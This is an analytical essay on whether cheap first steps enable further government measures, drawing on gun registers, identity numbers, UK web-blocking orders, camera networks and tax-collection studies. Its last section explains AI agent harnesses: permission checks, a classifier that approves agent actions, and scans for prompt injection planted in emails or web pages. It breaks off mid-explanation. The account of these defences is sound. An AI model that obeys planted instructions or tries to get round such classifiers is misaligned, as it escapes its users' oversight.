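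The collection has gone slowly. Walker's *Federal 'assault style' gun buy-back program makes MB debut* (2026) describes the mobile collection unit's visit to a town in Manitoba, where owners who had filled in an online form drove up by appointment and handed over their guns without leaving the car. Owners have to declare their guns to the government. Wilson's *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (2026), a gun-rights group's appeal to owners to pull out of the scheme, reports that they had declared 51,000 by late March 2026 and that the government had raised the number it said it would pay for from 136,000 to 155,000. Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) reported in October that owners had surrendered 41% of the banned guns and that the government had put off the rest until 2027 at the earliest. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*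 describes a government disclosure that lists C$58.4 million in payments to individuals but does not state the period.

The lost register may not fully explain the 41%, because Canadian owners have had other reasons to wait. *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear a challenge to the original ban, and that the amnesty now runs until 90 days after its ruling. An owner who does nothing until then risks losing the compensation but does not risk a criminal charge. The 41% also combines guns that were still on record with guns that were not. After 2012, owners still had to register the AR-15, which was in a restricted class, but not the Mini-14. Surrender rates for those two models would be better evidence of a register's value than any comparison between countries.

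The costs per gun in this table are calculated from the totals above.

| Ban | Banned guns on record beforehand | Guns collected | Share of banned guns | Administration per gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1997 | Legally held handguns | 162,000 | Not known | £52 |
| Australia, 1996 | In five of eight states and territories | 640,000 | 40–80% | A$89 |
| New Zealand, 2019 | Military-style semi-automatics | 61,000, including modified guns | From a quarter to nearly all | Up to NZ$570 |
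| Canada, from 2020 | Restricted types such as the AR-15 | Collection unfinished | 41% by October 2026 | No final figure |

New Zealand had the fewest records and spent by far the most per gun, even allowing for inflation and exchange rates, as we would expect from a cost-lowering slope. However, it also ran 605 local collection events for a fairly small number of guns, so much of the expense would have been the same with a complete register. The auditors in the three finished schemes also counted different things. The New Zealand figure leaves out ordinary police officers who helped part-time, so the true cost was higher still. These figures are consistent with a register making collection cheaper, but they are too rough to show by how much.

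### Registers that led to no confiscation

Several gun registers have existed for generations without anyone using them to take guns from their owners. The United States has required owners to register machine guns since 1934. When Congress banned the sale of new ones to private buyers in 1986, it let people keep those already registered. Canada has also registered handguns since 1934. In 2022, its government stopped nearly all sales and transfers between private owners but let people keep the handguns they had. Washington, D.C., closed its register to new handguns in 1976 and let residents keep those they had already registered.

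In these cases the register made a milder measure practical. A legislature that wants to stop new sales while letting existing owners keep their guns needs a way to tell old guns from new ones, and a register provides it. Without a register, the legislature may have to either ban the guns outright or leave them alone. So a register makes both confiscation and its main alternative easier, and it isn't obvious in advance which one a legislature will prefer.

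Canada's long-gun register led to its own abolition. The records had been expensive to assemble and needed constant updating as people bought, sold and inherited guns. A register with large running costs gives thrifty voters a reason every year to abolish it, whereas Volokh's street cameras gave them no reason to take the cameras down once they were paid for.

### The Social Security number

The US government began issuing Social Security numbers in 1936 to track workers' earnings, on which their pensions would depend. Volokh, following Swire, notes that officials promised the number would not become a national identity number. From 1946 to 1972 the card carried the words "not for identification".

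In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt issued Executive Order 9397, which told federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they needed a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals. The order cites "the interest of economy and orderly administration" and says that the government should avoid setting up additional numbering systems unnecessarily. The government was extending one programme's numbering system to others, and it gave lower cost as a reason.

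Yet agencies made little use of the order for almost twenty years. The number spread in the 1960s, when agencies were computerising their records and a common number became much more useful. In 1961 the Civil Service Commission adopted it for federal employees, and Congress authorised the tax authority to use it for taxpayers. Medicare, the health programme for older people created in 1965, printed a version of it on members' cards. In 1969 the Army and Air Force replaced their own service numbers with it. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led banks to collect it from customers.

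Congress then tried to slow the spread of the Social Security number. The Privacy Act of 1974 barred government agencies from denying people benefits for withholding their number, but it exempted uses that federal law required and older systems that already depended on the number. Two years later, the Tax Reform Act let states use the number for taxes, welfare and driving licences. A 1996 welfare law required states to record it on applications for marriage and professional licences, to help trace parents who owed child support.

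Not all of these uses needed the earlier ones. The tax authority was computerising the returns of tens of millions of people and would surely have paid for its own numbers if necessary. The benefit to it, b, was probably greater than F + m, the full cost of starting from scratch. For a state office that issues marriage licences, b was surely far smaller. Such an office would hardly have numbered the whole population to help trace absent parents, but it could add a box to a form. The later, smaller uses are therefore better evidence for a cost-lowering slope than the big early ones. Each new use also made the next more valuable, because two agencies that record the same number can match their files.

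Reducing the use of Social Security numbers has been expensive. As identity theft spread, their wide use became dangerous because anyone who learned a person's number could pose as that person. A 2008 order let federal agencies stop using the numbers where they had been required to use them. Congress also made Medicare remove the numbers from its cards, and from 2018 Medicare had to replace the cards of about 60 million people.

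### The Australia Card and the tax file number

Australia tried to introduce a general identity number all at once. In 1985 Bob Hawke's Labor government proposed the Australia Card, with a number and a central register covering the whole population, mainly to catch tax evasion and welfare fraud. The Senate rejected the bill twice. Hawke called an election in July 1987, using the rejected bill as the formal ground, and won, but protests grew over the following weeks. Opponents then noticed that the Senate could still block the regulations needed to start the scheme, and the government abandoned it. Swire's claim that people resist a new system more strongly than a new use of an old one rests partly on this defeat.

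The tax office already gave taxpayers numbers for internal use. A 1988 law strengthened that number, the tax file number, and had employers and banks ask for it. People could refuse to give it, but then paid the highest tax rate on the income concerned. The law largely confined the number to tax, but within about two years Parliament also required people claiming many kinds of welfare payment to supply it, and the Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act of 1990 let officials use it to compare tax records with benefit records. By then the government could do much of what it had wanted the Australia Card for.

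This case fits a cost-lowering slope well, because the same governing party wanted much the same result throughout and got further once it built on a number that already existed. Using that number reduced political difficulty as well as expense. It isn't a pure test, however, because the schemes differed. Nobody had to carry a tax file number or show it to a police officer, and Parliament passed a Privacy Act along with the 1988 law. Some Australians who had marched against the card may have found the weaker scheme acceptable on its merits. The tax file number also never became a general identity card, so opponents of the Australia Card kept part of what they had won.

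### Lower costs or a sudden shock

The gun bans, by contrast, followed massacres. The shooting at Dunblane explains why Parliament banned handguns in 1997. British police had already had certificates for 77 years, so the certificates alone can't explain the timing. *The Government Reply to the Second Report from the Home Affairs Committee* calls the 1997 legislation a proper response to the "tragic events at Dunblane". The Australian, New Zealand and Canadian governments all acted within a month of a massacre. This may be happening again in Australia. The encyclopedia entry *Gun laws of Australia* records that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, proposed another national buyback in December 2025, after the shooting at Bondi Beach. By then every state had been registering guns for decades.

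A shock isn't always enough either. Two mass shootings in Melbourne in 1987 led to an official recommendation for national gun laws, according to the Australian Senate's *Report by a Majority of Senators Attending the Inquiry*. Police ministers discussed most of the measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 but could not agree, the Australian National Audit Office reports. By 1996 there had been a much worse massacre, and the federal government was willing to provide about A$500 million. That money lowered the states' cost of a ban, but it came from a tax, not from a register.

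A massacre raises b, the value of a ban to the people deciding on it, while a register lowers the cost of carrying it out. After Christchurch, b was evidently so high that New Zealand went ahead without a list for most of the guns. The three Australian states without registers did the same in 1996. Registers therefore look unnecessary for a ban that follows a large enough shock, and the gun cases mainly support the narrower claim that records help officials find particular owners and measure compliance. New York City might be an exception, since its police already knew whom to write to when the council passed the ban, but too little is on record to tell whether that influenced the vote.

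The identity numbers are better evidence than the gun registers that lower costs are a cause of B. No disaster preceded the use of the Social Security number by the Civil Service Commission or on marriage licence forms, and the stated reason for the 1943 order was economy. Use of the tax file number grew in the years just after the public had rejected a new identity system, so a swing of opinion towards such systems is unlikely to explain the growth. In both countries, officials had a routine administrative task and a number that already covered most of the people they dealt with.

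## Two cases where the cost of the next step can be traced: web blocking and street cameras

In a 2011 British web-blocking case, the telecoms company BT had to tell a court how much it would cost to use an existing filter on a new kind of website. The history of the Social Security number includes no comparable figure for what it cost a marriage licence office to add a box to its form.

### What BT built Cleanfeed to do

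BT launched the filter, Cleanfeed, in 2004 to stop its customers from reaching images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that works to remove such images from the internet, keeps a list of web addresses where it finds them. It updates the list twice a day and sends it to internet providers in encrypted form. Most entries are single pages or parts of sites, so a provider that blocked everything at the same location would cut off a lot of lawful material.

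Cleanfeed avoids this by checking requests in two stages, as the High Court judge Arnold (2014) explains in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*. Each website has a numerical IP address, which it may share with many other sites. Cleanfeed first checks whether a customer's request is going to an IP address that hosts anything on the list. If it isn't, the request goes through as usual. Otherwise, Cleanfeed diverts it to a second set of machines, which refuse the request only if its full web address is on the list.

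BT paid a six-figure sum for Cleanfeed and later spent as much again on renewals and upgrades. Five employees supported it, apparently alongside other work. Day-to-day costs were low because the list arrived and took effect automatically.

### The price of blocking Newzbin2

Newzbin was a members' site that helped people find and reassemble pirated films from Usenet, an old network of discussion forums. Film studios won a copyright case against its operator in 2010. The site closed, but an almost identical one, Newzbin2, opened at the same web address under unknown operators who seemed to be abroad. With nobody in Britain to sue, the studios asked the High Court to make BT block the site. Their draft order, which SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reproduces, said that BT could comply by using Cleanfeed.

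BT opposed the order, arguing among other things that it had no actual knowledge of the infringements and that European law protected it as a "mere conduit" for other people's data (Prosser, 2011, *Court Requires ISP to Block Access to Site Providing Links to Pirated*). The court rejected these arguments in July 2011 and set the terms of the order in October. The order covered only customers whose service already had Cleanfeed (SCL, 2011, *Newzbin Block*).

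BT, which had to pay for the block, estimated that it would cost about £5,000 to set up, plus £100 each time the studios notified BT of a new address for the site. *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2 Piracy* (MarkJ, 2011) quotes the judge's finding that these figures supported his earlier view that the cost "would be modest and proportionate".

Cleanfeed's six-figure purchase price was at least £100,000, so setting up the block cost no more than a twentieth as much. In the earlier notation, F was at least £100,000 and m was about £5,000, rising to £10,000 after fifty notifications.

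But BT may not have needed anything like Cleanfeed to block Newzbin2, because the studios wanted the whole site blocked, not a few pages. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Will LBT be blocked?*, a security researcher whose doctoral thesis was partly about Cleanfeed expected BT to find it simpler to discard all traffic to the site than to send it through the filter. An internet provider can do that with its existing routers, but this also blocks any other site at the same IP address. Cleanfeed therefore made a *precise* block much cheaper, but it may have saved BT very little when blocking a site with its own IP address.

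### What the other providers used

The studios had treated the BT case as a test and planned to seek similar orders against the other large providers. By 2014 the five largest providers, which together served about 95% of British broadband users, were all blocking sites for copyright infringement. Arnold describes their systems and gives the costs to the nearest power of ten.

| Provider | Filter for child abuse images | System used for copyright orders | Cost of the system used for copyright orders |
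|---|---|---|---|
| BT | Cleanfeed | Cleanfeed, later joined by Nominum, which also ran parental controls | Six figures for Cleanfeed, seven for Nominum |
| Virgin | Web Blocker 2 | The same system, modified | Six figures |
| TalkTalk | Detica | A Huawei system first used for parental controls | Eight figures since 2010 |
| Sky | Mohawk | Hawkeye, used for nothing else | Six figures |
| EE | A separate system | Procera, which had other functions too | Seven figures, plus a six-figure monthly fee |

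Only BT and Virgin clearly reused the filter they had for child abuse images. TalkTalk instead reused equipment it had bought to let parents block pornography and gambling. Sky fits the idea of a cost-lowering slope less well, because it took the further step although the first step saved it little. It had owned a precise two-stage filter since 2006, yet in 2011 it spent a six-figure sum developing another one solely for copyright orders.

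The ruling against BT is a likelier reason, since Sky could expect an order of its own. Still, the studios had brought their test case against BT, which could comply for £5,000. If that low cost helped them win, it may have led to a rule that cost other companies far more.

### From films to watches and medicines

The blocking orders listed in the 2014 judgment covered 41 sites, 15 at the request of film studios, 25 for record companies and one for football's Premier League. That year Richemont, which owns Cartier and Montblanc, asked for blocks on six sites selling counterfeit watches, jewellery and pens. The law that let courts order blocks for copyright had no equivalent for trade marks, so the judge relied on the High Court's general power to grant injunctions.

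The providers hardly disputed that one more block would be cheap. Arnold found that they already had the technology and had bought much of it for other reasons, in particular to block child abuse images and offer parental controls. The providers objected to the cumulative cost. Richemont alone had confirmed about 46,000 infringing sites, and the most popular of the six it had picked ranked about 5.6 millionth in the world. This troubled Arnold, who granted the orders only "after some hesitation".

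The Cartier sites are better evidence of a cost-lowering slope than Newzbin2, because blocking them was probably worth more than m but much less than F + m. It is hard to imagine anyone buying a six-figure filter to block a Cartier site that ranked 5.6-millionth in the world by popularity, but the studios might well have paid for a filter themselves if that had been the only way to get rid of Newzbin2.

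Richemont didn't have to pay for carrying out the orders either, since providers had customarily borne that cost until then. Its main expense was going to court. An unopposed application by the film studios cost around £14,000 per website, and Complete Music Update puts the cost of watching for new addresses and notifying the providers at about £3,600 per website. By 2014, then, lawyers' fees limited further blocking more than the price of the technology did.

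In 2018 the UK Supreme Court decided who should pay for web blocking. In *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another*, Sumption (2018) divides the providers' costs into five kinds: buying the equipment, managing it, setting up each block, updating it, and dealing with any errors or attacks that result. The providers accepted the first two, most or all of which they would have had anyway. The court ruled that the trade mark owner must pay the other three, because the providers had done nothing unlawful and the owner got all the benefit.

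The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that intervened in the case, had feared that if providers paid, companies would ask for increasingly trivial blocks. The ruling partly addresses this worry, because a company now has no reason to request a block that is worth less to it than m. But the company doesn't have to contribute to F, so it can still afford many blocks that would never have justified building a filter.

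Companies did not rush to use this opportunity. In July 2019, TorrentFreak's *UK Pirate Site Blocking Requests Have Stopped, For Now* reported that the main film and music bodies had targeted no new British sites in years, although they were still adding new addresses for old ones. Neither gave a concrete reason. The pause seems to have begun before the Supreme Court ruling, so the change in who paid is unlikely to have caused it.

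Blocking has since spread to medicines. In October 2025 the High Court ordered six providers to block four sites that sold counterfeit or unlicensed versions of drugs made by Novo Nordisk, the company behind Ozempic and Wegovy. The judge gave the reasons in *Novo Nordisk A/S & Anor v British Telecommunications & Ors* (Mellor, 2026). The application was apparently the first of its kind about prescription medicines, and it relied partly on criminal offences under medicines law and partly on the company's trade marks. The medicines regulator had failed to get one of the sites taken down and had asked the company for help. The judge accepted that the providers could use their "existing systems" and that the cost would again be "modest and proportionate".

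By June 2026 Novo Nordisk had found more than 130 other sites. In *Novo Nordisk A/S v British Telecommunications PLC*, Johnson (2026) added seven of them to the order and let the company add others without returning to court if they met confidential criteria. He was sceptical at first, partly because a private company would be acting as a kind of enforcement agency. The regulator's support helped persuade him. The providers didn't object as long as the company met their costs. Site operators can still ask the court to change the order, which also has an expiry date.

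Film studios had won a similar order in May, according to ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access to Internet Piracy* (2026). It lasts six months, can be extended, and covers any piracy service that meets defined criteria. Under orders like these, a judge approves the criteria once, and the company then sends the providers a notice for each new site. This saves most of the £14,000 that had been the largest recorded cost of blocking a site.

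ISPreview puts the number of sites blocked in Britain in the hundreds, or thousands including their proxies and mirrors (copies of a site at other addresses). Nobody seems to have an exact figure. TorrentFreak's *New Cloudflare Pirate Site Blocking May Already Involve Thousands of Domains* attributes this to companies adding new addresses after each order without publishing them.

### Statute, precedent and price

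Cleanfeed can't explain why British courts had the power to order blocks for copyright infringement. That power comes from 2003 regulations implementing a European directive, and BT launched Cleanfeed the following year. For seven years the courts had both the power and a cheap way to use it, but no studio obtained an order. Newzbin's move out of reach in 2010 explains the timing better than either.

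Precedent explains much of what followed. After BT lost, the providers stopped opposing copyright orders and judges decided most applications on paper. The early orders also produced evidence that blocking worked. In 2014 the court could look at traffic to sites already blocked, and by 2026 it accepted that blocks had cut British visits by 98% on average. This evidence raised b, the value of the next block, without making that block any cheaper to carry out. In its account of its 2026 order on the website Creative First, the film industry credits a "years-long track record" of earlier orders and doesn't mention cheap filters.

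The price mattered in a more limited way, because a court has to consider whether a block would be too costly or complicated for the provider before ordering it. A filter that is already running makes that test easy to pass, so the money BT had spent on child protection also made the film studios' case easier to win. We can't tell whether the studios would have lost if BT had needed to spend £100,000. In the Cartier case, the judge called the providers' costs an important factor but did not think they were enough on their own to refuse the orders.

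### Street cameras and face recognition

In Volokh's camera vote, face recognition costs nothing extra once the city owns the cameras. In Detroit, the city signed a three-year contract in 2017, for about $1 million, to add face-recognition software to an existing police camera network. The city had started that network, Project Green Light, in 2016. Petrol stations, shops and other businesses buy the cameras, which stream video to the police. By 2019 more than 500 businesses had joined and had spent more than $2 million on equipment, at roughly $4,000 or more each. The software therefore cost perhaps half as much as the cameras, though the city itself had paid for few of them.

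The software Detroit had already bought could search live video, but the city's police commissioners ruled this out in 2019 after public protests. They limited the police to searching with still images, and only in investigations of violent crimes and home invasions. In 2020 the city council voted to extend the software contract for about $220,000. Detroit thus added face recognition to its camera network, but not the constant scanning that most worried opponents.

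Britain has had dense networks of street cameras for decades, yet its police have mostly used live face recognition from vans with their own cameras. When London's Metropolitan Police began a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon in October 2025, it put up new ones on lamp posts. An old camera mounted high to watch a crowd often gives a poor view of faces, so much of the older network doesn't count towards F for face recognition. The police have had to buy most of what they needed.

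Ordinary video and number-plate records are easier to reuse. London installed cameras in 2003 to read the number plates of drivers who owed its congestion charge, and in 2007 the government gave counter-terrorism police live access to the data. San Diego approved a project of about $30 million in 2016, largely for energy-saving street lights, some with cameras for counting traffic. In 2018 detectives realised the footage could help solve crimes and began asking for it, at very little extra cost. Many residents learned only later that the lights had cameras. After protests, the mayor ordered the cameras off in 2020. The council approved a new system with number-plate readers in 2023, but the city had to buy new equipment for it.

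*The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA, a private non-profit group in New Orleans, had been running face recognition on more than 200 cameras that the police did not own and sending automatic alerts to officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance allowed the police to use face recognition only to look for particular suspects in serious cases. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts that April.

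The cheapest additions involve Flock Safety, an American company that rents number-plate readers to police forces for around $3,000 per camera per year. A force can choose to share its records with one other force, a whole state or the whole country, and wider sharing costs nothing extra. In May 2025 the news site *404 Media* reported that local police had been searching the national network for federal immigration officers. Early in 2026 the police in Mountain View, California, switched off their Flock cameras after finding that forces in other states had been able to search the city's records. The department said the nationwide setting had been on for several months in 2024 without its permission.

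Because these cities rent their cameras, they can also end their contracts without writing off a large investment. Austin, Texas, let its Flock contract lapse in June 2025. Evanston, Illinois, announced two months later that it would end its own, after state officials found that the company had given US border agents access to Illinois records, which broke state law.

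## Statistical studies: do taxes that are cheap to collect go on to rise?

In 1942, when Congress was considering whether employers should deduct income tax from wages, Martin Popper of the National Lawyers Guild wrote to warn a House committee that taxes that are easy to collect tend to be "extended and expanded with similar ease". He was particularly worried about the low-paid, because he feared that Congress would use the ease of collection to lower the income at which people start to pay. Volokh quotes the warning in a footnote on tools that a first step might supply.

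Congress adopted this deduction from wages, called *withholding*, in 1943. According to Twight's *Evolution of Federal Income Tax Withholding*, most of the public had opposed it between 1914 and 1942. The economist Milton Friedman helped introduce it while working at the Treasury. He wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had thought about the war and hardly at all about the longer run. He wrote that it had never occurred to him that he was helping build the machinery for a government he would later criticise as much too large.

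Taxation is the best place to measure a cost-lowering slope because many governments have adopted the same collection methods at different dates, and their later tax rates and revenues are on record. Adopting a collection method is the first step, A, and raising the tax is the further step, B.

Revenue can rise after A for other reasons. A government may adopt the machinery because it already wants more money. People who used to evade the tax may start paying it, which raises revenue even if rates stay the same. Taxpayers may notice the tax less and so resist increases less. One tax can also rise without total taxation rising, since the government may use the new money to replace a tax that was harder to collect.

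### Efficient taxes and big governments

The *deadweight cost* of a tax is the harm it does beyond the money it takes, for example when people work less or go to great trouble to avoid it. In *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, Becker and Mulligan (2003) argue that when taxes do less of this harm, taxpayers press the government less to restrain its growth. A more efficient tax should then lead to more revenue and spending. In a broad sample of countries from 1973 to 1990, they found that countries with broad taxes and fairly flat rates tended to have larger governments.

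Causation could also run the other way, because a government that intends to spend a lot has good reason to choose an efficient tax. Becker and Mulligan looked at wartime defence spending, oil shocks and grants between governments, and concluded that spending did not determine the tax structure. That helps, but countries with broad, flat taxes differ from others in more ways than a comparison between countries can allow for. Deadweight cost is also broader than collection cost, since much of it falls on taxpayers and never appears in a tax office's budget.

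### Withholding in the American states

The American states offer a better comparison because they adopted withholding for their own income taxes at different times, from Oregon in 1948 to North Dakota in 1987. In *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?*, Dušek (2006) compared revenue changes in states that had just adopted withholding with changes over the same years in states that had not. His estimates cover 1944 to 1980 and the 29 states that already had a broad income tax in 1944.

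Dušek estimates that withholding raised income tax revenue by 23.7% at unchanged tax rates, or by about 27% if the logarithms in his equation are converted exactly. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to about 50%. The gain was immediate and mostly lasted, though some of it was temporary because a state that switched to withholding collected two years' tax in the first year. Dušek attributes the gain mainly to better compliance, since employers now paid the tax before workers could evade it.

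In the earlier notation, Dušek thinks withholding probably raised F, the cost of setting up the system, and lowered m, the cost of collecting a further dollar. Popper predicted that legislatures would respond by taxing more. Dušek found no sign of this in the tax rates. The top rate rose by about 3% and the lowest rate fell by about 3%, both within the margin of error. But his data don't include the personal exemptions that Popper worried about, so if a state lowered its exemptions when it adopted withholding, the extra revenue would look like better compliance.

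To find out why revenue rose, Dušek also looked at taxes that withholding did not affect. If the only change were that income tax became cheaper to collect, a state should rely more on it and less on its other taxes, so revenue from those should fall. If the state simply wanted more money, revenue from all its taxes should rise.

| State tax | Share of tax revenue before withholding | Estimated change in revenue | Standard error (percentage points) |
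|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 15% | +29.4% | 2.4 |
| Corporation income | 6% | +8.1% | 4.0 |
| Sales | 54% | +6.4% | 1.8 |
| Other | 24% | −3.1% | 2.3 |
| All taxes | 100% | +7.7% | |

States also raised sales taxes, and raised corporation tax rates by about 11%, at around the time they adopted withholding. Neither tax is deducted from wages, so the states evidently wanted more money. The average state's debt had also risen from 45% to 53% of its revenue in the year before it adopted withholding.

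Dušek calculates that cheaper collection accounts for at most 3.9 percentage points of the 7.7% rise in total revenue, and possibly for none of it. The rest came from the demand for revenue that led states to adopt withholding. Over the whole period, he attributes about 9% of the growth in state income taxes and about 3% of the growth in overall state taxation to withholding. He adds that withholding may have affected the federal tax differently, so Friedman could still be right about that tax.

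Later work confirms the jump in revenue but makes the finding on rates less clear. In *Tax Withholding and the Size of Government* (2023), Bagchi and Dušek estimate the gain at about 28%, close to the 29% in their earlier article, *The effects of introducing withholding and third-party reporting on tax collections* (2021). They also find that states raised their tax rates as they adopted withholding, which seems to fit Popper's prediction. They interpret the rate increases as further evidence that states adopted withholding because they needed revenue. The timing fits that interpretation, though some legislatures may have raised rates further because they knew the tax would now be easy to collect.

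The estimates miss two parts of the history that bear on the slope. Federal withholding probably made state withholding cheaper, since employers were already deducting one income tax from wages. Yet most states took more than 15 years to follow, and Dušek found that states that already raised a lot from income tax were the most likely to adopt it. None of his indirect measures of the cost of adopting withholding was clearly related to adoption, so lower costs alone evidently didn't make states adopt it sooner.

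The other feature suggests a larger effect. Dušek's estimates cover only states that already had an income tax, but ten more states introduced one between 1961 and 1976, all with withholding from the start. If even a few of them did so because the tax was easy to collect, that would matter far more than a small change in rates, and the estimates can't show it.

More recent changes in tax administration have also improved compliance without an obvious rise in rates. From 2012, Pennsylvania required all employers to withhold local income tax and replaced a patchwork of collectors with one per county. Bagchi first estimated that compliance rose by about 14%, none of it due to changes in tax rates or in what was taxable. In the version published in 2025, the estimated rise in collections is about 9%. Because both reforms took effect together, withholding may explain only part of the increase.

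Electronic filing is a clearer case of governments sharing administrative systems. *Does Taxpayer Assistance Encourage Income Tax Compliance*, a 2026 conference paper, cites earlier research by Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches showing that most states with an income tax built their own electronic filing programmes on the federal one, while states without an income tax made no changes. The federal system made filing cheaper for governments that already taxed income, but this doesn't show whether they then taxed it more heavily.

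### Value added tax: more taxation or different taxation

A value added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production, with credit for the tax their suppliers charged them. By 2000, every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had one except the United States, where opponents call it a "money machine". Keen and Lockwood (2006), in *Is the VAT a Money Machine?*, distinguish two versions of this claim. The weak version is that countries with a VAT raise more revenue than similar countries without one. The strong version adds that the VAT causes the difference.

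By 2003 the average OECD country had raised its standard VAT rate by 3.7 percentage points since introducing the tax, and its total tax revenue had grown by 5.7% of GDP. These figures alone don't show that the VAT caused the growth in revenue, because government was growing for other reasons in those decades. Keen and Lockwood therefore analysed 30 OECD countries from 1965 to 2004, allowing for differences such as income and the size of the farm sector.

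Their first estimate is that a VAT adds about 3 points of GDP to total tax revenue. This falls to about 1 point once they allow for changes that affected all countries in the same year. When they instead allow for each country's tax level in the previous year, the basic estimate is too small to distinguish from zero. More detailed versions, which let the effect vary between countries, imply that adopting a VAT would increase tax revenue by 0.5% to 2.1% in a typical country without one.

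Those gains are only the immediate ones. In the same equations, about 85% of any change in a country's tax level carries over to the next year, so a small gain that recurs each year builds up. Calculated from the published coefficients, the eventual gain would be between 3% and 16%, a range wide enough to fit either a mild slope or a fairly steep one.

Keen and Lockwood tested for causation in two ways. One was to check whether past VAT revenue helps to predict total tax revenue. It does so only weakly (p = 0.095) after allowing for economic conditions, whereas past total revenue predicts VAT revenue somewhat better (p = 0.041). This suggests that the growth of government increased reliance on the VAT at least as much as the reverse.

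The other test, like Dušek's, looks for a fall in other taxes. In one of their main estimates, each extra point of GDP from an existing VAT eventually adds about 0.9 points to total revenue, so other taxes fall slightly. The standard error is about 0.2, so other taxes may not have fallen at all. However, having a VAT is associated with lower total revenue before counting what the VAT raises. Together, these coefficients imply that a VAT raising 7.2% of GDP, the OECD average in 2005, would eventually add about 2 points of GDP to total taxation and replace about 5 points of other taxes.

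Keen and Lockwood take the offset as support for the strong version, though they stress that the effect may not be large. They also report finding no sign, in a larger sample, that their results were biased by which kinds of countries adopt a VAT. In *The value added tax*, a later article, Keen and Lockwood (2010) show why a rise in total revenue isn't necessarily a cause for alarm. If a government is setting taxes as well as it can, a new tax makes extra revenue less costly to raise if and only if it also leads the government to collect more. One would therefore expect a moderate rise after a successful reform, but also if a government had found an easy way to tax too much.

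### Tolls that drivers stop noticing

The largest rise in any of these studies is in road tolls. For *E-ZTax* (2009), Finkelstein assembled the toll histories of 123 American toll facilities. Many had switched at different dates to electronic collection, which deducts the toll from an account as the car drives through, and some had not switched. She estimates that once electronic payment had levelled off, at about 60% of tolls, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would have been with cash alone.

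Cheaper collection is a poor explanation for the higher tolls. If an operator saves ten cents on every car, each additional car becomes more profitable, which is a reason to lower the toll and attract more traffic. Electronic payment does make it easier to charge awkward amounts, because nobody needs exact change, and shorter queues may make drivers willing to pay more. Finkelstein considers such explanations unlikely to account for her results, and her other evidence points to the toll's visibility.

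In May 2007 Finkelstein surveyed 214 people at a large antiques show in Massachusetts, chosen because many visitors would have come by toll road. People who paid electronically were much less aware of what they had paid than people who used cash, and she found the same gap among regular commuters. Her survey evidence is consistent with electronic payers overestimating the toll. Even so, someone who doesn't know the toll is unlikely to notice when it goes up, and she found that traffic became less sensitive to toll increases after facilities introduced electronic collection.

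The effect of elections is more informative. Raising a toll is politically riskier in an election year, so politicians tend to avoid it. Finkelstein found that this pattern weakened under electronic collection. Politicians have less reason to worry about voters when voters hardly notice the toll, but lower collection costs alone would not have this effect. Swire similarly claims that people resist a new system more than its later, less visible uses, though Finkelstein's evidence is better than Swire's own examples.

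Withholding could also have made income tax less visible, since workers never have the money in their hands. Dušek doubts that taxpayers can be fooled all the time about how much they pay. Most people have to look at their income tax once a year when they file a return, and it is a large sum, whereas they may never look at what they pay in a small toll. Keen and Lockwood point out that a government can require shops to show VAT separately, as Canada and Italy do.

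### How far the results carry over

Withholding raised state income tax revenue by about a quarter almost immediately, but slopes that depended on someone making a further decision were slow or hard to detect. Cheaper collection raised total state taxation by 4% at most. VAT may have had a larger effect, but over many years. So Popper was right to expect that a tax that is cheaper to collect would grow, though much of the growth came from enforcing existing rates and replacing other taxes.

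These percentages don't carry over to gun registers or street cameras. Almost everyone accepts some taxation, and a legislature can choose any rate, so making a tax slightly cheaper to collect can lead to a slightly higher rate. When people can only accept or reject a measure, a small fall in its cost usually changes nothing, but it can reverse the outcome if the vote is close. The toll result doesn't depend on anyone wanting higher tolls, and might carry over better to measures that people would oppose if they noticed them, though gun confiscation isn't one of these because few owners would fail to notice it.

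As in the camera vote, lowering the cost of a measure can't get it passed if most people oppose it on principle. Volokh cites a 1999 national survey in which 54% of people in the Northeast supported banning handguns for nearly everyone except the police, compared with 30% to 41% in other regions. On those figures, a gun register might have changed the result of a vote on a ban in the Northeast, but not elsewhere.

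## How agent software turns new authority into a setting

Once a road has electronic tolling, raising the toll means changing a number in a computer. Giving an AI agent more authority can be just as small a change, because all its tool calls pass through the same few pieces of software. A company that builds this software to let the agent do one thing, such as search a mailbox, can then reuse most of it to let the agent do something else.

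Without agent software, a person has to act on a model's answer. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how a model with no tools lists the steps, and the user then has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email.

### What happens when an agent acts

An agent works in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. They call the software that runs it the *harness*. Suppose someone asks a mail assistant to tell a supplier that Thursday suits for a delivery:

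1. The harness gives the model the request, along with a list of the available tools and the details each one needs.
2. The model returns a tool call for sending the email. Nothing has left the mailbox yet.
3. The harness checks the tool call against the permission rules and shows an approval prompt if they require one.
4. If the call goes through, the connector passes it to the mail service with an *access token*, a string of characters that the service issued when the user linked the account.
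5. The mail service checks that the token covers sending, and sends the message.
6. The connector returns the result, such as a confirmation or an error, and the harness adds it to the text that the model works from next.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an elaborate version of the check in step 3. The harness lets through read-only tools, anything the user's rules allow, and edits to files inside the project. A second model, the *classifier*, judges everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards no, and then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. Another check scans tool results before they reach the agent for *prompt injection*, which means instructions that an attacker has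 planted in an email or web page to hijack the agent.

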